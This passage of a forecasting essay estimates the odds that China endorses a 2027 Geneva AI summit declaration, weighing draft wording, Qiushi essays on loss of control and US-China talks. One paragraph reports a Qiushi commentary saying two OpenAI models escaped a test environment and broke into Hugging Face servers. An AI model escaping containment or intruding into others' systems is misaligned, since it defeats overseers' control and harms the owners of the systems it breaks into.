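|---|---|---|
| General, voluntary and open to all | About 85% | China has accepted such texts from four different hosts, and similar ones at the UN and G20 |
| Contains thresholds or shared testing | About 30% | China refused the only civilian example, but Chinese institutions have since begun similar work |
| Drafted by a small group for its own members | About 5% | China would probably not receive an invitation |

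The middle estimate covers cases with very different odds. If each government sets its own thresholds, the chance that China endorses is perhaps 50%, since it is already grading AI risks at home. If the network of safety institutes sets them, the chance is probably nearer 15%.

Beijing doesn't seem to object to every form of shared testing. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, launched an evaluation initiative at a UN agency's summit in Geneva in July 2026. The academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. China would be more likely to endorse a Swiss text that recognised this work alongside that of the institutes than one built on the institutes alone.

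If there is a 75% chance that any Geneva declaration will be general and a 25% chance that it will contain thresholds or shared testing, the chance that China endorses it is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 30%, or about 71%. That is close to the 67% that Laplace's formula gives without any theory. The rule becomes useful only once a draft shows which kind of declaration to expect.

The most likely result in Geneva is that China endorses a general text. This would also be the least informative result, because "always endorses" and the rules about thresholds, general texts and the letter "o" all predict it. If China refused such a text, that would be strong evidence against all four. If it endorsed a text with common thresholds, that would refute the two rules based on wording and strengthen "always endorses".

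### What to watch beforehand

In Paris and New Delhi, a nearly final draft existed 11 or 12 days before the declaration appeared. On the same timetable, the Geneva text would be nearly complete by about 10 June 2027. The best clues would be verbs that give governments a task, a date for finishing it, and the name of the body that does the work. Allowances for national circumstances would suggest the opposite. A forecaster should classify the draft and record the result before the list of endorsers comes out, to avoid fitting the coding to the answer. Ideally, a second person would do the same independently.

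The summit's programme will also help predict China's answer. China is less likely to sign if a smaller group meets first and the wider group is then asked to support its work, as in Seoul. A Chinese role in the Road to Geneva consultations would make a signature more likely, as would a foreign ministry briefing that links the summit to China's own plans, like the one a few days before Paris.

News that a vice-premier was coming would be encouraging, but the absence of one would mean little.

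### The Qiushi essay and other possible changes

All these forecasts assume that Beijing still wants roughly what it wanted between 2023 and early 2026. The most interesting reason to doubt this is an essay of 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), signed Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people do not expect and could even threaten human survival.

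The essay also contains two complaints that would fit in a text like the Seoul ministers' statement. The first is that countries lack common rules for reporting software flaws, including common thresholds for acting on them, and that this delayed the response to several incidents in 2026. The second is that falling trust between the major powers has held back cooperation on joint risk assessment. A government that believed both would have a reason to want shared definitions.

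Other passages are much more familiar. Qing Yuan criticises unnamed countries for bypassing the UN to form club-like circles and for imposing their values on others. A follow-up on Qiushi's website on 27 November recommends safety red lines that nobody may cross, but opposes pushing a single regulatory template. It advises starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and working through the UN and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. The follow-up could be used to support a forecast that China will refuse to sign in Geneva as easily as a forecast that it will sign.

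Chinese alarm about loss of control had been growing for months. Xi Jinping called for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control" in a July speech in Shanghai, according to MIRI. A week later, a commentary on Qiushi's website discussed how two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. It treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed the incident partly on weak American attention to safety. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

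Matt Sheehan calls the November essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on Chinese reactions to the essay. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down AI.

The essay justifies only a small change to the forecasts. It somewhat raises the estimated chance that China will sign a text about loss of control if the UN is in charge or China helped draft it. It hardly changes the estimate for a small group, the arrangement Qing Yuan attacks.

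Direct talks with Washington could matter more. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. If the two governments settle on limits, both could accept the same wording in Manchester, and a text with thresholds would no longer mean accepting other people's definitions. They might also decide they no longer need a wider agreement.

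A serious accident could change China's answer faster than either of these. The Seoul statement called for governments to plan for severe risks that most had not yet seen. China would consider the next such call after a year in which its own party journal described AI attacks on city water and power systems.

Beijing could show at the New York session in May, a month before Geneva, whether the essay's language has become policy. The 30% estimate will be too low if its delegation proposes a defined limit for dangerous models there, but it won't need to change if the delegation repeats the Initiative and talks mainly about capacity-building.
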